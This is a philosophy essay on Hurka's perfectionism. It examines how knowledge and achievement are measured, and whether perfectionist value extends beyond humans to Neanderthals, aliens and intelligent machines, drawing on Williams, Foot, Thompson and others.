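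Many people will object that this ignores whether the goal is worth achieving. Finding a cure for cancer seems much better than winning a chess tournament, even if both require equally complex plans. James Griffin held that an achievement has value only if its goal is independently good. Hurka replies with the example of games, drawing on Bernard Suits's analysis in *The Grasshopper*. A golfer's goal, getting a ball into a hole, is trivial, and the rules forbid the easiest method, carrying the ball there by hand. Yet we admire people who master golf or chess. If the admiration makes sense, the value must lie in how they reach the goal.

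Hurka doesn't have to say that the cancer researcher and the chess player do equally well overall. The cure benefits patients, and wanting to help them is virtuous, so the researcher's work has other kinds of value even if it is no greater as an achievement. I find this reply plausible given the lectures' list of goods, but a human-nature perfectionist cannot use all of it, since Hurka thinks virtue does not fit the human-nature framework. Such a perfectionist could still count the benefit to patients, who can go on to develop their own natures.

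A similar objection applies to knowledge. Aristotle once thought that the best knowledge is of the best things, the unchanging divine substances. Hurka replies that understanding pleasure is no better in itself than understanding pain. But some knowledge seems important because of whom it concerns. Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that could give people the inner feelings of any life they chose. Hurka says that on the machine you would lack knowledge, "especially of your place in the world". A truth about one person's place in the world has very little extent. It might have high dominance, since she can use it to explain much else about her life, but that isn't obviously why it matters to her.

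Evil goals are a harder problem. The formal measure would rate carrying out a complex plan to torture thousands of people as a considerable achievement. Hurka describes two possible responses. A perfectionist could say that the achievement has some value but that the torturer's vice outweighs it, though Hurka concedes that this may be hard to guarantee. Or a perfectionist could say that an evil goal cancels the value of achieving it. The measure would then no longer be purely formal, but it could still treat good and neutral goals alike.

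### An absolute scale

The same task can be easy for one person and very hard for another, so a measure of difficulty could be relative to the person. Gwen Bradford measures the difficulty of an achievement by the effort it takes. On her view, tying a shoelace can be an achievement for someone whose disability makes it a struggle. But a virtuoso violinist who plays a very hard piece effortlessly achieves nothing by playing it, though he may have achieved a great deal in the years it took him to learn.

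Hurka thinks the performance is plainly an achievement. He also argues that if only effort mattered, people would have little reason to improve their skills, since skill lets them do the same things with less effort or harder things with the same effort. He doesn't deny that effortful success has value, but he claims that doing something complex is also valuable, and that this value depends on a person's goals and not on her abilities. *The Elements of Well-Being* agrees that extended and difficult achievements are more significant than narrow and easy ones, but adds that a smaller achievement may still benefit a person more overall, for example by bringing her more pleasure.

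Hurka measures excellence on an absolute scale. Suppose one person could reach a score of 20 but reaches 10, while another could reach only 5 and does so. The first person does better on Hurka's scale, with 10 against 5, although the second would do better on a scale relative to potential, with 100 per cent against 50.

Potential does matter to what people ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Hurka, says that someone with extraordinary potential who settles for a modest level of development has not fully met the requirements of perfectionist morality. This is consistent with an absolute scale. Someone who reaches 10 but could have reached 20 should have done more, but she has still achieved more excellence than someone who reaches 5.

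A person's situation also affects whether something counts as knowledge or achievement at all. Whether a belief is justified depends on the evidence she has, and whether she acts competently depends on the means available to her. But once she has known or achieved something, the quality of that knowledge or achievement doesn't depend on how much more she could have done.

### Physical perfection

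Extent and dominance apply to beliefs and goals, so they cannot measure the development of the body. A healthy person has some physical perfection, and a trained athlete has more, because her heart and lungs can support much more strenuous activity. Many activities develop more than one part of human nature. A mountaineer who plans a route and then climbs it exercises practical rationality as well as her body.

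Hurka gives much more attention to the mind than to the body. In the book he argues that physical perfection has less value than theoretical or practical rationality, which he considers roughly equal in value. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his list in the later book *The Best Things in Life* consists of pleasure, knowledge, achievement, virtue and friendship, and so leaves out physical perfection.

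### Combining the three

To assess a whole life, a perfectionist has to combine the theoretical, practical and physical perfections. Suppose we can score all three on one scale, in that order. One woman has a life of (6, 6, 6). Another has a life of (12, 12, 0), because she knows and achieves a great deal but a severe illness has reduced her physical score to zero. Adding the scores gives 18 for the first life and 24 for the second, while multiplying them gives 216 and 0.

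Hurka defends what he calls balancing, on which the relative value of one more unit of a perfection depends on how much of each perfection a person already has. Under addition, by contrast, a unit of knowledge is always worth the same amount of achievement. If a scholar has 12 units of knowledge and 3 of achievement, multiplying them gives a score of 36. One more unit of knowledge would raise her score to 39, while one more unit of achievement would raise it to 48.

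Multiplying the scores is only one way to reward balance, and a harsh one, since it makes a life with no physical perfection worth nothing, however much the person knows. If we instead add the square roots of the scores, the balanced life gets about 7.3 and the unbalanced life of (12, 12, 0) about 6.9, but a life of (16, 16, 0) gets 8. If physical perfection also counts for half as much as the others, the balanced life gets only about 6.1, and the life of (12, 12, 0) ranks higher. These rules are not Hurka's, but they show that someone who values balance can still rank a life with great intellectual achievements and poor health very highly.

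One objection to balancing different goods is that it seems to favour dilettantes, who do a little of everything and nothing well. Hurka replies in his 1987 article *The Well-Rounded Life* that trying to balance them has practical drawbacks as well as benefits. Someone who divides her time among ten instruments will probably never play any of them well. He concludes that for most people the best life involves moderate specialisation.

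### Which parts of the measure are specifically human

The measures of knowledge and achievement include nothing specifically human. To score someone's knowledge, we need to know which of her beliefs are true, what evidence she has, how much of the world the beliefs concern and which of them she uses to explain others. To score her achievements, we need to know her goals, how competently she pursued them and how they fit together. Neither score requires knowing her species. Sorting truths into kinds does rely on a judgement about variety, but that judgement concerns the truths, not who knows them.

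In explaining why generality is valuable, Hurka says that people who grasp truths about distant times, or who carry out long plans, use rational powers that other animals lack. This comparison need not bring back the test of distinctiveness that he rejected. When he discusses Bradford's objection that an ordinary conversation is complex without being an achievement, he says that being distinctive of humans is not what matters as such. He reasons that if human lives have value that animals' lives lack, it must come from properties that humans have and animals don't, such as the ability to use language. This argument doesn't imply that language would be less valuable if other beings had it.

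Physical perfection is different, because we cannot tell whether a body functions well without knowing what kind of body it is. A resting pulse of 45 can be a sign of fitness in a human runner but would be dangerously low in a mouse. If we measured speed or strength directly instead, cheetahs would have more physical perfection than any human sprinter. If physical perfection means the good functioning of a human body, a being without such a body cannot have any. How much this lowers its total depends on how the score is combined with those for knowledge and achievement. If the scores are added, the being gains nothing for its body, but if they are multiplied, its total is zero.

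## The view that the theory covers humans only

Anyone who knew a machine's beliefs and goals could score its knowledge and achievements on Hurka's measures, and the machine might score higher than the physicist. But someone who thinks the theory covers only humans can accept that score and still deny that it makes anything good. Similarly, a greyhound that ran alongside Olympic sprinters might have the fastest time, but it wouldn't have won the race.

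### The case for a literal reading

Hurka presents his theory as one about humans. In a passage from *Perfectionism* that *Prudential Perfectionism* quotes, he writes that certain properties "make humans humans" and that a good life develops them to a high degree. His moral principle likewise concerns the development of all humans, and Haji quotes him on how to calculate the total. One way is to start from the perfection that humans achieve at particular times, work out the value of each life, and then combine those values. No stage of this calculation includes a machine's discoveries. Almost thirty years later, in his Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy article (2021), Hurka still describes narrow perfectionism as a view about "our shared human nature".

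This wording is not strong evidence by itself, because writers on ethics often say "humans" when they aren't considering other beings. A medical textbook that says humans need vitamin C doesn't deny that guinea pigs need it too.

A better argument is that human-nature perfectionists value the physicist's understanding because it develops human nature, which the machine's understanding doesn't do. Suppose two people arrive at a café at noon, and only one had promised to be there. Both do the same thing, but only one keeps a promise, so the other's arrival lacks whatever is good about keeping a promise. Similarly, the machine may understand the tides as well as the physicist does, but the perfectionist's reason for calling her understanding good doesn't apply to the machine's. Someone who replies that understanding is good wherever it occurs has switched to objective-goods perfectionism.

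A search found no statement by Hurka on whether his theory covers rational aliens or intelligent machines. He compares human and animal powers in his lectures, but the lectures don't start from human nature, so we can't infer from the comparison how far a theory based on human nature would extend. His remark that additional norms apply to the "almost-human" may be more relevant, since it shows he doesn't assume that beings outside the human kind, as he defines it, have no claim on us.

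### No verdict, zero value or a further principle

"The theory covers only humans" could mean that the theory implies nothing about the value of other beings' excellence, that this excellence has a value of zero under the theory, or that other beings' value depends on some further principle. These readings are easy to confuse because, under all three, the machine's discoveries add nothing to the total that we should promote according to Hurka's principle.

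Suppose a machine on an uninhabited planet worked out the whole of physics, and no human ever learned of it. If the theory assigns this knowledge zero value, the universe is no better than if the machine had never run. (The same knowledge could still be very useful if the machine taught it to us, since we would then develop our own rationality.) If the theory instead leaves the value of the knowledge open, it is like the medical textbook, and a person who knows only the theory cannot tell whether the knowledge is worth anything. A perfectionist who relies on a further principle might say that Hurka's theory describes the human good, and that another part of ethics covers what is good in the lives of dogs, aliens or machines.

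A literal reader's choice among these claims should depend on how much of ethics the theory is meant to explain. Haji quotes Hurka's aim of defending a theory deep and general enough to be "the basis of all moral claims". If a principle about human development is that basis, no independent principle gives value to anything else. Suppose we must choose between two futures with exactly the same human lives, one of which also contains the machine on its distant planet. Human development is equal in both, so we would have no reason to prefer either. Even if the theory assigns no value, positive or zero, to the machine's knowledge, the effect on our choice is the same as if that knowledge were worth nothing.

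The same reasoning has unattractive results for animals. If only human development matters in the end, torturing a dog is wrong only because of its effects on humans, such as making the torturer more callous towards other people. Perfectionists who don't count pain as an evil have some trouble explaining why human pain is bad, but they can say that severe pain stops people from thinking and carrying out their plans. If the theory covers only humans, they can't give a similar explanation of why the dog's pain is bad.

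It therefore seems more plausible to treat the theory as an account of the human good and use further principles for other beings. Hurka's later list of goods includes pleasure, which many animals feel, so he no longer relies on human development alone. But this version of the human-only view leaves largely open whether the machine's knowledge has value, because a further principle might be that knowledge is good in any mind that has it. Someone who accepted both this principle and Hurka's theory would value the machine's knowledge.

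### Williams on the human prejudice

A perfectionist who wants to exclude the machine's knowledge altogether needs a reason to think that being human matters in itself. Bernard Williams, whose example of making fire raises a problem for perfectionists, defends something like this view in his essay *The Human Prejudice*.

Williams begins by rejecting the idea of a cosmic point of view. Renaissance thinkers mostly assumed that humans had a definite importance in the scheme of things, either as the most perfect creatures or as sinners whose fate especially concerned God. Williams thinks that people who call us insignificant specks in a vast universe often make the same assumption, since they imagine a cosmic scale on which we rank very low. If there is no such scale, human activities can be important only from some particular point of view, such as our own. We can then put humans first because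 they are more important to us, without claiming that they are more important absolutely.

Critics call this preference "speciesism" and compare it with racism and sexism. Williams replies that the attitudes work differently. When racists had to justify themselves, they appealed to further, false claims, such as that black people were less intelligent. But if we hear that human beings are in a burning building, we send help without asking how intelligent they are. "They're human" already seems to be a reason. Williams admits that the preference could still be a prejudice despite this difference.

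Peter Singer, the best-known opponent of speciesism, thinks that killing a person is especially serious because persons have properties such as rationality and self-awareness. Williams asks why these properties should matter if being human does not. Critics could answer that we value them, but we also value being human. They could also answer that a world with rational beings in it is simply better, but Williams thinks this relies on the cosmic scale again.

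Singer, a utilitarian, would appeal instead to suffering and happiness, which an ideal observer could take into account impartially. Williams objects that a being who really took on all the suffering in the world would find it unendurable and want to destroy the planet. Singer and the bioethicist Julian Savulescu reply that such an observer would take on all the happiness too. Grau's *A Sensible Speciesism* (2016) defends Williams by comparing the observer with Alyosha in *The Brothers Karamazov*, who refuses to create a world of happy people if doing so requires torturing one child. The comparison isn't decisive, because refusing to create a world is very different from destroying one whose inhabitants want to go on living.

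Williams ends with a story about intelligent, benevolent aliens who have much more experience than we do of running peaceful societies. They have found that too much attachment to one's own species causes conflict, so they propose to painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our culture. Some humans would want to cooperate and others to resist. Williams thinks the resisters would be appealing to loyalty to their species, an ethical idea that we already use but seldom have to state, because no other animal can argue with us about it. He then imagines that the aliens, after studying our history fairly, conclude that this part of the universe would be better without us. He asks, "Which side are you on?", and doubts that someone who rejects all loyalty to species could be sure of having a principled reason to object.

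Singer answers that he is on the side that does what is right, even in the imaginary case where that means removing humans. Savulescu says self-interest could justify people in resisting. Grau thinks Savulescu's reply does not answer Williams's question, which was whether someone with a universal morality could justify resistance on moral grounds.

If Williams is right, we can be loyal to humanity without having to show that humans score well on some neutral list of properties. But this doesn't establish that only human excellence is good. Williams claims that humans matter more to us, and he thinks a humane person will also care about animals. Grau allows that in some circumstances an animal could have a moral status equal to a human's or higher, and he doesn't try to say how much being human counts for. The aliens could also be loyal to their own species for the same kind of reason.

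Using Williams to support Hurka raises a deeper difficulty, because Hurka holds that developing human nature is simply good, not just good from a human point of view. If it is a mistake to say that a world with rational beings in it is simply better, it seems equally mistaken to say this of a world in which humans develop their nature. Hurka could reply that things can be good in themselves without any cosmic scale, but then Singer and the objective-goods perfectionist could say the same about rationality. So Williams may give the physicist a reason to care more about human science than about the machine's, but no reason to think that the machine's science is worthless.

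### Neanderthals and nomads

Savulescu also objects that species membership is arbitrary. He says that being human is merely a matter of having certain chromosomes or being able to interbreed with certain other organisms, and that these facts have no moral importance in themselves. Grau replies that the everyday idea of a human being is the one that matters in ethics, and that people had this idea long before they knew about chromosomes.

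Savulescu and Grau disagree about a case in which we discover that half the people we know are made of silicon compounds instead of carbon compounds. Savulescu expects that we wouldn't be very bothered, and concludes that species doesn't matter to us. Grau thinks we wouldn't be bothered because we would still regard our silicon neighbours as human. Grau's description of our reaction seems fair, though it also shows that the everyday idea of a human doesn't have the boundaries a biologist would draw.

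In *Prudential Perfectionism*, Dorsey raises a similar problem for perfectionism about well-being. These perfectionists say that the good for an *x* is to flourish as an *x*, and they usually put "human" in place of *x*. But Dorsey is also a philosopher, an omnivore and a fan of the Kansas City Royals. He asks why his good should depend on his being human and not on his being one of these other things.

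Suppose that Neanderthals had survived. They cannot interbreed with us, but over time the two groups have come to trade, form friendships and live in the same societies, and they do not differ significantly in intellect or language. According to the traditional theory, the good for a human is to develop human nature and the good for a Neanderthal is to develop Neanderthal nature. Dorsey finds it absurd that a human and a Neanderthal working in the same laboratory would therefore have fundamentally different goods.

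A traditional perfectionist could answer that if the same kinds of rationality are essential to both species, what is good for each scientist would be much the same in practice. The problem is worse for a perfectionist whose theory covers only humans. When the two scientists make a discovery together, this perfectionist counts the human's share and either says nothing about the Neanderthal's share or gives it no value. It is hard to believe that a difference in ancestry could matter this much when both scientists know the same things and worked equally hard to learn them.

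Dorsey's other case concerns two humans, one from a nomadic society and one from a settled society. We could say that the nomad's good consists in travel and life in a small mobile community, and the settled person's in security and a permanent home. Dorsey doesn't believe that their goods are fundamentally different, and he finds it unclear why being human or non-human should make such a difference if being nomadic or settled does not.

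One could reply that travelling and settling down are two ways of fulfilling the same human nature. Dorsey agrees, but says this doesn't explain why the nomad's good is to fulfil human nature and not the nature of a nomad. One could also reply that being human is more fundamental to what we are. Dorsey asks what "fundamental" means here, since a category could be fundamental in metaphysics, in biology or in ethics. If it means fundamental to a person's good, the reply only repeats the claim he is questioning.

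A slightly better reply for a follower of Hurka is that a nomad can settle in a town and still be the same individual, but it's doubtful that anyone could stop being human and still exist. Being human would then be essential to the nomad in a way that being a nomad is not. Hurka's definition of an essential property is not enough for this reply, because it concerns what a thing needs to belong to a given kind. By that definition, moving from place to place is presumably essential to nomads. The reply also needs the claim that some kinds are essential to their members.

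Even with that claim, the reply works only for the nomad. If being human is essential to the human scientist, being a Neanderthal is just as essential to her colleague, so this gives no reason to count only the human scientist's excellence. The reply also doesn't explain why a person's good should depend on what is essential to her. Dorsey's own category, "valuer", could include both scientists.

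### Could an AI count as human?

Another response to the Neanderthal case is that Neanderthals would be human in the sense that matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "human" has more than one meaning, which people who discuss human nature often miss. If the word can cover Neanderthals and silicon neighbours, perhaps it can also cover an AI.

Sauchelli considers a version of this question in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*. Philosophers who warn that AI might destroy humanity rarely explain who belongs to humanity. Toby Ord does, and he says it should include any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to. If some AIs were such agents, humanity might survive even if only those AIs did.

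According to Sauchelli, whether an AI could be one of us depends on what kind of thing we are. Animalists believe that each of us is a human organism, so a computer cannot be one of us. They could extend their view to later species that descend from ours and keep features such as language, culture and complex societies. These descendants would then count as some of us, but a computer still would not, no matter how much of our culture it had absorbed.

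Other philosophers believe that we are minds. Many people think that if surgeons moved your brain into another body, and your memories and character went with it, you would wake up in the new body. This suggests that you are not the same thing as the organism you left behind. If we are minds, an AI could be one of us as long as it had the right kind of mind. Being extremely good at achieving goals would not be enough, because our identity may also depend on consciousness and on continuity of memory, intentions and character. No ordinary computer could have these if they require living tissue, but one might if functionalists are right that a mental state depends on its role and not on what it is made of. Sauchelli doubts that AI systems, at least current ones, are some of us, because it is unclear whether the relevant kind of consciousness is possible in digital form, but adds that they might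 deserve moral recognition anyway, as some animals do.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns proposes that "humanity" in discussions of extinction should mean human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, partly because it may matter to us that beings with human bodies carry on our achievements. Sauchelli objects that we would need a strong reason to care about this sort of kinship. Williams would presumably reply that loyalty to one's own kind doesn't need a further reason.

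Hurka's theory holds that a body with organs like ours is essential to humans, so it fits better with Finneron-Burns's definition. If we call a computer human, we have to give up this claim about the body, and physical perfection is no longer part of the human good. We would also have little reason to deny that an alien with the same kind of mind is human, even if it had no connection with Earth.

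By then "human" would mean little more than "having a mind like ours". Dorsey makes a similar point about T. H. Green, who took a human being to be any being that is responsible for its actions and capable of practical reason. Many beings outside our species could fit this description, and some members of our species don't. A perfectionist who uses the word in Green's way can include the machine if it has these capacities, but their theory is then no longer limited to our species.

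## The view that each kind of being has its own standard

Human-nature perfectionists say that a human's good is to flourish as a human. A perfectionist can generalise this to say that anything's good is to flourish as the kind of thing it is. The view could then apply to machines without counting them as human.

A cat flourishes as a cat by stalking, climbing and seeing well at dusk. If it never learns about the tides, it isn't missing any part of its good. A woman who spent her days dozing and chasing birds would be missing a great deal, even if she did both as well as any cat. The formula also explains what is bad about torturing a dog better than the human-only view does. A badly injured dog can't run or play, so the injury damages the dog's own good, whatever it does to the torturer's character.

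To apply the formula, we need to know what it means to flourish as a member of a given kind. One could use a version of Hurka's test and look for the properties essential to each kind. Philippa Foot and Michael Thompson, two philosophers who draw on Aristotle, look instead at how a kind of creature lives.

### Life-forms

Foot set out her view in *Natural Goodness* (2001). In a passage that Levy (2009) quotes, she says there is plainly something wrong with the hearing of a gull that cannot distinguish its own chick's cry, or the sight of an owl that cannot see in the dark. We also judge human sight and memory by the life of our own species, and Foot asks why we shouldn't judge the human will the same way. On her view, an unjust person has a defect of will, much as the owl has a defect of sight.

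Thompson, in *Apprehending Human Form*, explains where such standards come from. He imagines a jellyfish expert who finds a specimen on a distant reef that seems to have too many mouths, short tentacles and an extremely thin upper part. She takes it for a cross jelly, a species she already knows, and supposes that pollution has deformed it. Then she finds that this reef and another many miles away are full of similar creatures. She has discovered a new species, which she names the umbrella jelly. Nothing about the first specimen has changed, but she now judges it to be quite sound apart from a few broken tentacles, though it would have been badly deformed as a cross jelly.

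The expert writes a monograph with sentences such as "the umbrella jelly has 144 tentacles" and "the egg develops into a polyp". Thompson calls these natural-historical judgments. Together they describe the life-form of the species, or how life goes for a creature of this kind, and they fit together because each part or stage has a function in the rest. They aren't statistical claims. Only a tiny fraction of the eggs become adults, since otherwise jellyfish would soon fill the seas, and 144 is probably not the average number of tentacles.

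Thompson's *The Representation of Life* gives a rule for moving from these descriptions to evaluations. If the *S* is *F*, and this *S* is not *F*, then this *S* is defective in that it is not *F*. For example, the umbrella jelly has 144 tentacles and this one has 143, so it is defective in lacking one. If the premise were that most umbrella jellies have 144 tentacles, it would follow only that this one is unusual.

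Thompson defends holding an individual to a description of its kind by arguing that we already rely on the kind when we describe the individual. If the expert dissects a young jelly, she can identify its reproductive organs only because she knows how jellies of this kind reproduce, since this animal has never reproduced and never will. Similarly, cell division is reproduction in a bacterium but growth or maintenance in a human body.

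Hurka's essences consist of properties that every member of a kind must have. A single human who cannot reason, such as the child with a severe brain abnormality, is therefore a counterexample to the claim that reason is essential to humans. Life-forms allow exceptions, so "cats can see" is a true natural-historical judgment even though some cats are born blind. On Thompson's view, the child can be fully human, rather than "almost-human", even though she lacks something that humans characteristically have.

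The two approaches also differ on whether there is a point at which a being has enough of a good trait. Hurka's measure sets no such point for a person's understanding. On the life-form view, an umbrella jelly with 144 tentacles has all the tentacles it should have, and one with 200 would be no better. A perfectionist who relies on life-forms can explain why it is bad for a human to be unable to reason, but has more trouble explaining why Newton did better than a sensible shopkeeper.

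### No common scale

If a house cat can't see that a tomato has ripened, there is nothing wrong with its eyes, although a human with the same eyesight would have a defect. An umbrella jelly doesn't need to see at all. Thompson adds that a hare that moved like a healthy tortoise would be lame.

If standards depend on kinds in this way, there seems to be no common scale of flourishing across living kinds. To show that a hare flourishes more than a tortoise, we would need a standard for some wider kind that includes both, such as animals, because each animal's own standard applies only to its kind. But animals as such have no particular way of life, since some fly and others spend their adult lives attached to rocks. Thompson likewise thinks that the real subject of a natural-historical judgment is always the most specific kind.

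Percentages don't solve the problem. Suppose a tortoise is 90 per cent of the way to being a perfect tortoise and a hare is 60 per cent of the way to being a perfect hare. The percentages measure how close each is to its own standard, but they don't show that the tortoise has more of some good that both have. Similarly, someone who has finished 90 per cent of a crossword and run 60 per cent of a marathon hasn't necessarily achieved more in the crossword.

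The lack of a common scale may also help people who think humans have special moral importance. In *Humanism*, Setiya (2019) defends the view that we have reasons to care about humans that don't extend to other animals, and that humans have rights against us that animals lack. If these claims depended on humans scoring higher than animals on a scale of mental capacities, they might not cover people born with severe cognitive disabilities, some of whom could score lower than some animals. Setiya holds that these people have equal worth, and that being human is itself ethically relevant. Without a common scale, nobody can use a low score to rank them below an animal.

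The same reasoning would apply to a superintelligence if it belonged to a kind with its own standard. It could be an excellent or a poor member of its kind, but it would have no rank on the human scale. If it ruined a century-long project through a careless mistake that other machines of its kind never make, it might be a poor example of its kind, even though no human could have carried out half the project. The physicist who explained the tides could be an excellent human being, and falling short of what a superintelligence can do would not count against her.

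A defender of this view can admit that the machine knows more than the physicist, just as we can measure how much faster hares run than tortoises. The defender denies only that knowing more means doing better when the two beings belong to different kinds. Thompson points out that a pine tree could be badly deformed as a pine and still win a prize at a bonsai exhibition. Similarly, a machine's top marks on a measure designed for humans would not show how well it was doing as the kind of thing it is.

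This view also leaves open whether a good example of a kind is good in itself. A tapeworm flourishes by attaching itself firmly to someone's gut, but few people think flourishing tapeworms make the world better. Hurka wants to know what is simply good and what we should promote. A kind-relative standard doesn't answer this unless we add that the flourishing of some or all kinds is simply good, and we would need some other basis for deciding which kinds.

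A designed system may not belong to a kind in Foot and Thompson's sense. *Foot's Grammar of Goodness* quotes Foot as saying that natural goodness belongs "only to living things themselves and to their parts, characteristics, and operations". We also apply standards to artefacts, as when we say that the point of a carburettor is to mix air and fuel. But Thompson thinks such standards depend on someone having made the relevant judgments, whereas there are life-forms that nobody has ever recognised. A maker's purpose also doesn't alter the functions in a life-form. If God had created an animal to provide pink fur along the banks of the Monongahela, this would not change what the fur did in the animal's own life. Thompson also says that an accidental physical duplicate of himself would have no life-form and would not even be alive. A designed AI therefore seems to have a standard only in the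 way a carburettor does. Someone with a looser idea of a kind can still apply the general formula to the AI, but needs another account of where the standard comes from.

### Mutants, aliens and the Great Red Dragon

If each kind has its own standard, we have to know which individuals each standard covers. In *Aristotelian Naturalism vs. Mutants, Aliens, and the Great Red Dragon*, Woodcock (2018) argues that Foot's followers cannot explain this consistently. He presents three cases and thinks the replies Foot's followers give to the first two leave them unable to answer the third.

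The first case concerns mutants. Meerkats warn one another of predators with alarm calls, but some ancestor must have begun to do this when it was not yet normal for its species. By the standard of the time, that animal seems to have been defective, although a later meerkat with the same disposition is sound. The same problem arises for early humans with an unusual capacity for sympathy. Woodcock grants that Foot's followers can reply that natural-historical judgments don't simply report what is typical at a given time. We bring an idea of how an animal lives to our observations, and we can revise that idea. An emu with small wings looks defective if we think of emus as birds that fly, but not if we think of them as flightless.

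Some mutations are harder to judge. A meerkat with a louder alarm call is better at something meerkats already do, but the first vervet monkey to give a special call for eagles was doing something new. Foot's followers can't count a trait as an improvement just because it helps an animal survive. Groll and Lott, two of her defenders whom Woodcock quotes, say that what benefits a living thing helps it to live well "as the kind of thing it is". Foot's followers therefore have to decide whether the new call belongs to the vervet's way of life or changes it. Woodcock thinks they can handle such cases by revising their description of the species.

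The second case is about aliens who reason much as we do. Human standards don't apply to them, so Foot's theory seems to leave open whether they should be honest or just. Her followers could say that the same norms apply to all rational beings. Woodcock objects that they would then be defending Kant's ethics with an unnecessary account of species added. He allows that they could instead say each species has its own norms, but species that live and cooperate in similar ways will probably have similar ones.

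Thompson says that we know as little about what a Martian would have reason to do as about how well a Martian ought to see. He suggests that Foot and her allies should perhaps "confess to immoralism about the Martians", that is, accept that a Martian who gave no weight to justice might have nothing wrong with him.

Woodcock takes his third case from Thomas Harris's novel *Red Dragon*. Francis Dolarhyde, a serial killer, believes he is turning into the dragon in a painting by William Blake. He says he began as a man but has become something greater, and he regards his victims as no more important than slugs. If it is characteristic of lions to kill hyenas, perhaps it is characteristic of red dragons to kill humans.

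Woodcock thinks Foot's followers cannot appeal to Dolarhyde's genes and body to show that he is a deluded human being, because they answered the mutant case by denying that biological facts settle the standards for a kind. A Kantian could say that Dolarhyde must respect other people because he is a rational agent, whatever his species, but Foot's followers gave up that reply when they allowed aliens to have their own norms. They could accept that human norms bind only those who think of themselves as human, but Foot wanted to say that even a committed Nazi has reason not to kill innocent people.

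Woodcock expects Foot's followers to answer that we discover life-forms by studying living things, so Dolarhyde cannot invent one. This answer seems good, because one man's beliefs about himself don't amount to a way of life for a kind of creature, with its own pattern of birth, growth and reproduction. Foot's followers can also distinguish which kind an individual belongs to from what that kind's standard is. Having human parents could make Dolarhyde human even if biology doesn't settle the standard for humans. But the mutant case remains difficult, because we can know that an unusually sympathetic early human had human parents without knowing whether her sympathy was a defect.

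### Do the facts determine a life-form?

Even when we know which individuals belong to a species, we may not be able to tell what its life-form is, because the facts fit more than one account of it. Lewens (2019), in *Species natures*, calls this a problem of underdetermination.

Promises provide an example, since some people keep them and others break them when they can get away with it. As Woodcock reports, Alasdair MacIntyre pointed out that people who break promises could form a lasting part of the human population. One natural history might therefore include "humans keep their promises", and another "humans keep their promises when someone is watching". A person who secretly breaks a promise is defective according to the first, while the second counts as defective a person who keeps a costly promise even though nobody would ever know if they broke it. Counting the two groups wouldn't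 settle which history is correct, since natural-historical judgments aren't statistics, and neither would finding that both groups survive and reproduce.

Thompson has a possible answer for humans, because he denies that we learn about our own life-form only by observation. We already treat considerations of justice as reasons, and *The Representation of Life* argues that this is part of what makes them reasons for us. But not everyone agrees that they are reasons. In Plato's dialogues, Callicles argues that justice is merely a convention and that a human being who takes it seriously is worse for doing so. Thompson admits that our confidence in justice is, at a certain level, groundless. His answer also doesn't extend to other rational species, since we could learn about their life-forms only by observation.

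Lewens raises a further problem from psychological work on "folk essentialism", the common tendency to think that living kinds have hidden natures. If people would think this way whatever species were really like, the fact that life-forms seem obvious to us is weak evidence that they exist. He is willing to accept Thompson's claim that we presuppose life-forms whenever we describe living things, but he sketches a Kant-inspired view on which life-forms aren't real and we project them onto the world.

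If life-forms are something we project, they cannot provide a standard independent of how we think. The jellyfish expert could still call a specimen deformed, and her work might not change at all. It would matter much more to a perfectionist, who thinks some lives are good whatever anyone thinks of them.

### Can two species share reason but have different standards for it?

The life-form view and Hurka's theory give different answers about species that reason in the same way. Thompson discusses "twin humans", creatures exactly like us who live on a planet that developed independently of ours. He says they have a different life-form from ours, just as their languages are different from ours even if every word sounds and means the same. On the life-form view, they would therefore have their own standard. Hurka's theory bases the standard on essential properties. If we generalise his principle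 so that every being should develop its own essential properties, and reason is essential to both species, then both should develop reason, and his measure of how well they do so would be the same on both planets.

Thompson's comparison with sight shows how standards for reason could differ between species. He argues that any being with practical reason must be able to reason about means to its ends, but need not be able to treat a promise as a reason to act. There might be a species whose members reason only about how to get what they want. A member who broke a promise for personal gain could be reasoning well, while a human who did the same would be reasoning badly. Both species would have practical reason, but in different forms, just as cats and humans have different forms of sight.

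This example makes it plausible that two species can have different standards when they reason differently. It doesn't help much with twin humans, because the same description would fit their lives and ours. A physicist who explained the tides on their planet would be excellent in the same respects as one who explained the tides on ours. One could insist that the two physicists belong on separate scales, but the scales would be identical, and it is hard to see why we couldn't compare the results. Refusing to compare them seems as arbitrary as claiming that a human and a Neanderthal working in the same laboratory have fundamentally different goods.

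Separate standards are also harder to imagine for theoretical reason. Different species may need to know different things, and creatures living in the dark beneath ice might have little use for astronomy. But whether the evidence supports a belief about the tides doesn't depend on who holds the belief. A Martian whose only reason for believing that our tides follow the moon was a dream would have poor grounds for the belief, even if relying on dreams were characteristic of Martians.

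A follower of Hurka could therefore accept the general formula and still compare members of different species. Each being's kind would determine which properties it should develop, so a cat would have no reason to construct theories and a being without a body would have no reason to become athletic. But if the same property were essential to two kinds, one measure of its development would apply to both. The physicist's understanding would be good because it developed human nature, and the Martian's because it developed Martian nature, but if they understood the same things equally well, they would score the same on Hurka's measure.

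## The view that one standard covers every rational being

A perfectionist who bases each species' good on its own nature needs one explanation of why a human physicist's understanding of the tides is good and another of why a Martian's is. It would be simpler to say that both are good because understanding the tides is a way of using reason well. One standard would then cover every rational being, whatever its species.

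### The argument from shared rationality

Much of the support for this view comes from Hurka's own theory. He allows that other beings could share the properties that make up human nature, and his measures of knowledge and achievement don't mention species. If a Martian has the same capacity for reason as the physicist and develops it just as far, it is hard to see why only the physicist's development of it should be good.

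But the argument also needs the premise that developing reason is good because of what reason is, not because reason is essential to humans. A literal reader of Hurka's theory rejects this premise. On that reading, the Martian develops the same capacity as humans but lacks the human nature that makes developing it good, like the person who arrived at the café without having promised to be there.

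One reason to accept the premise is that we would probably go on valuing reason even if we stopped thinking it essential to us. Suppose everyone came to agree that the child with a severe brain abnormality is fully human, and so that humans can lack reason. People would revise their account of human nature, but hardly anyone would conclude that understanding the tides had never been worth anything. A defender of Hurka's original theory could reply that this shows only that we are reluctant to give up the belief that reason is valuable, not that the belief would still be true. That is possible, but the defender then needs independent evidence that properties get their value from being essential. Other properties that may be essential to humans, such as the capacity to suffer hypothermia, don't provide any.

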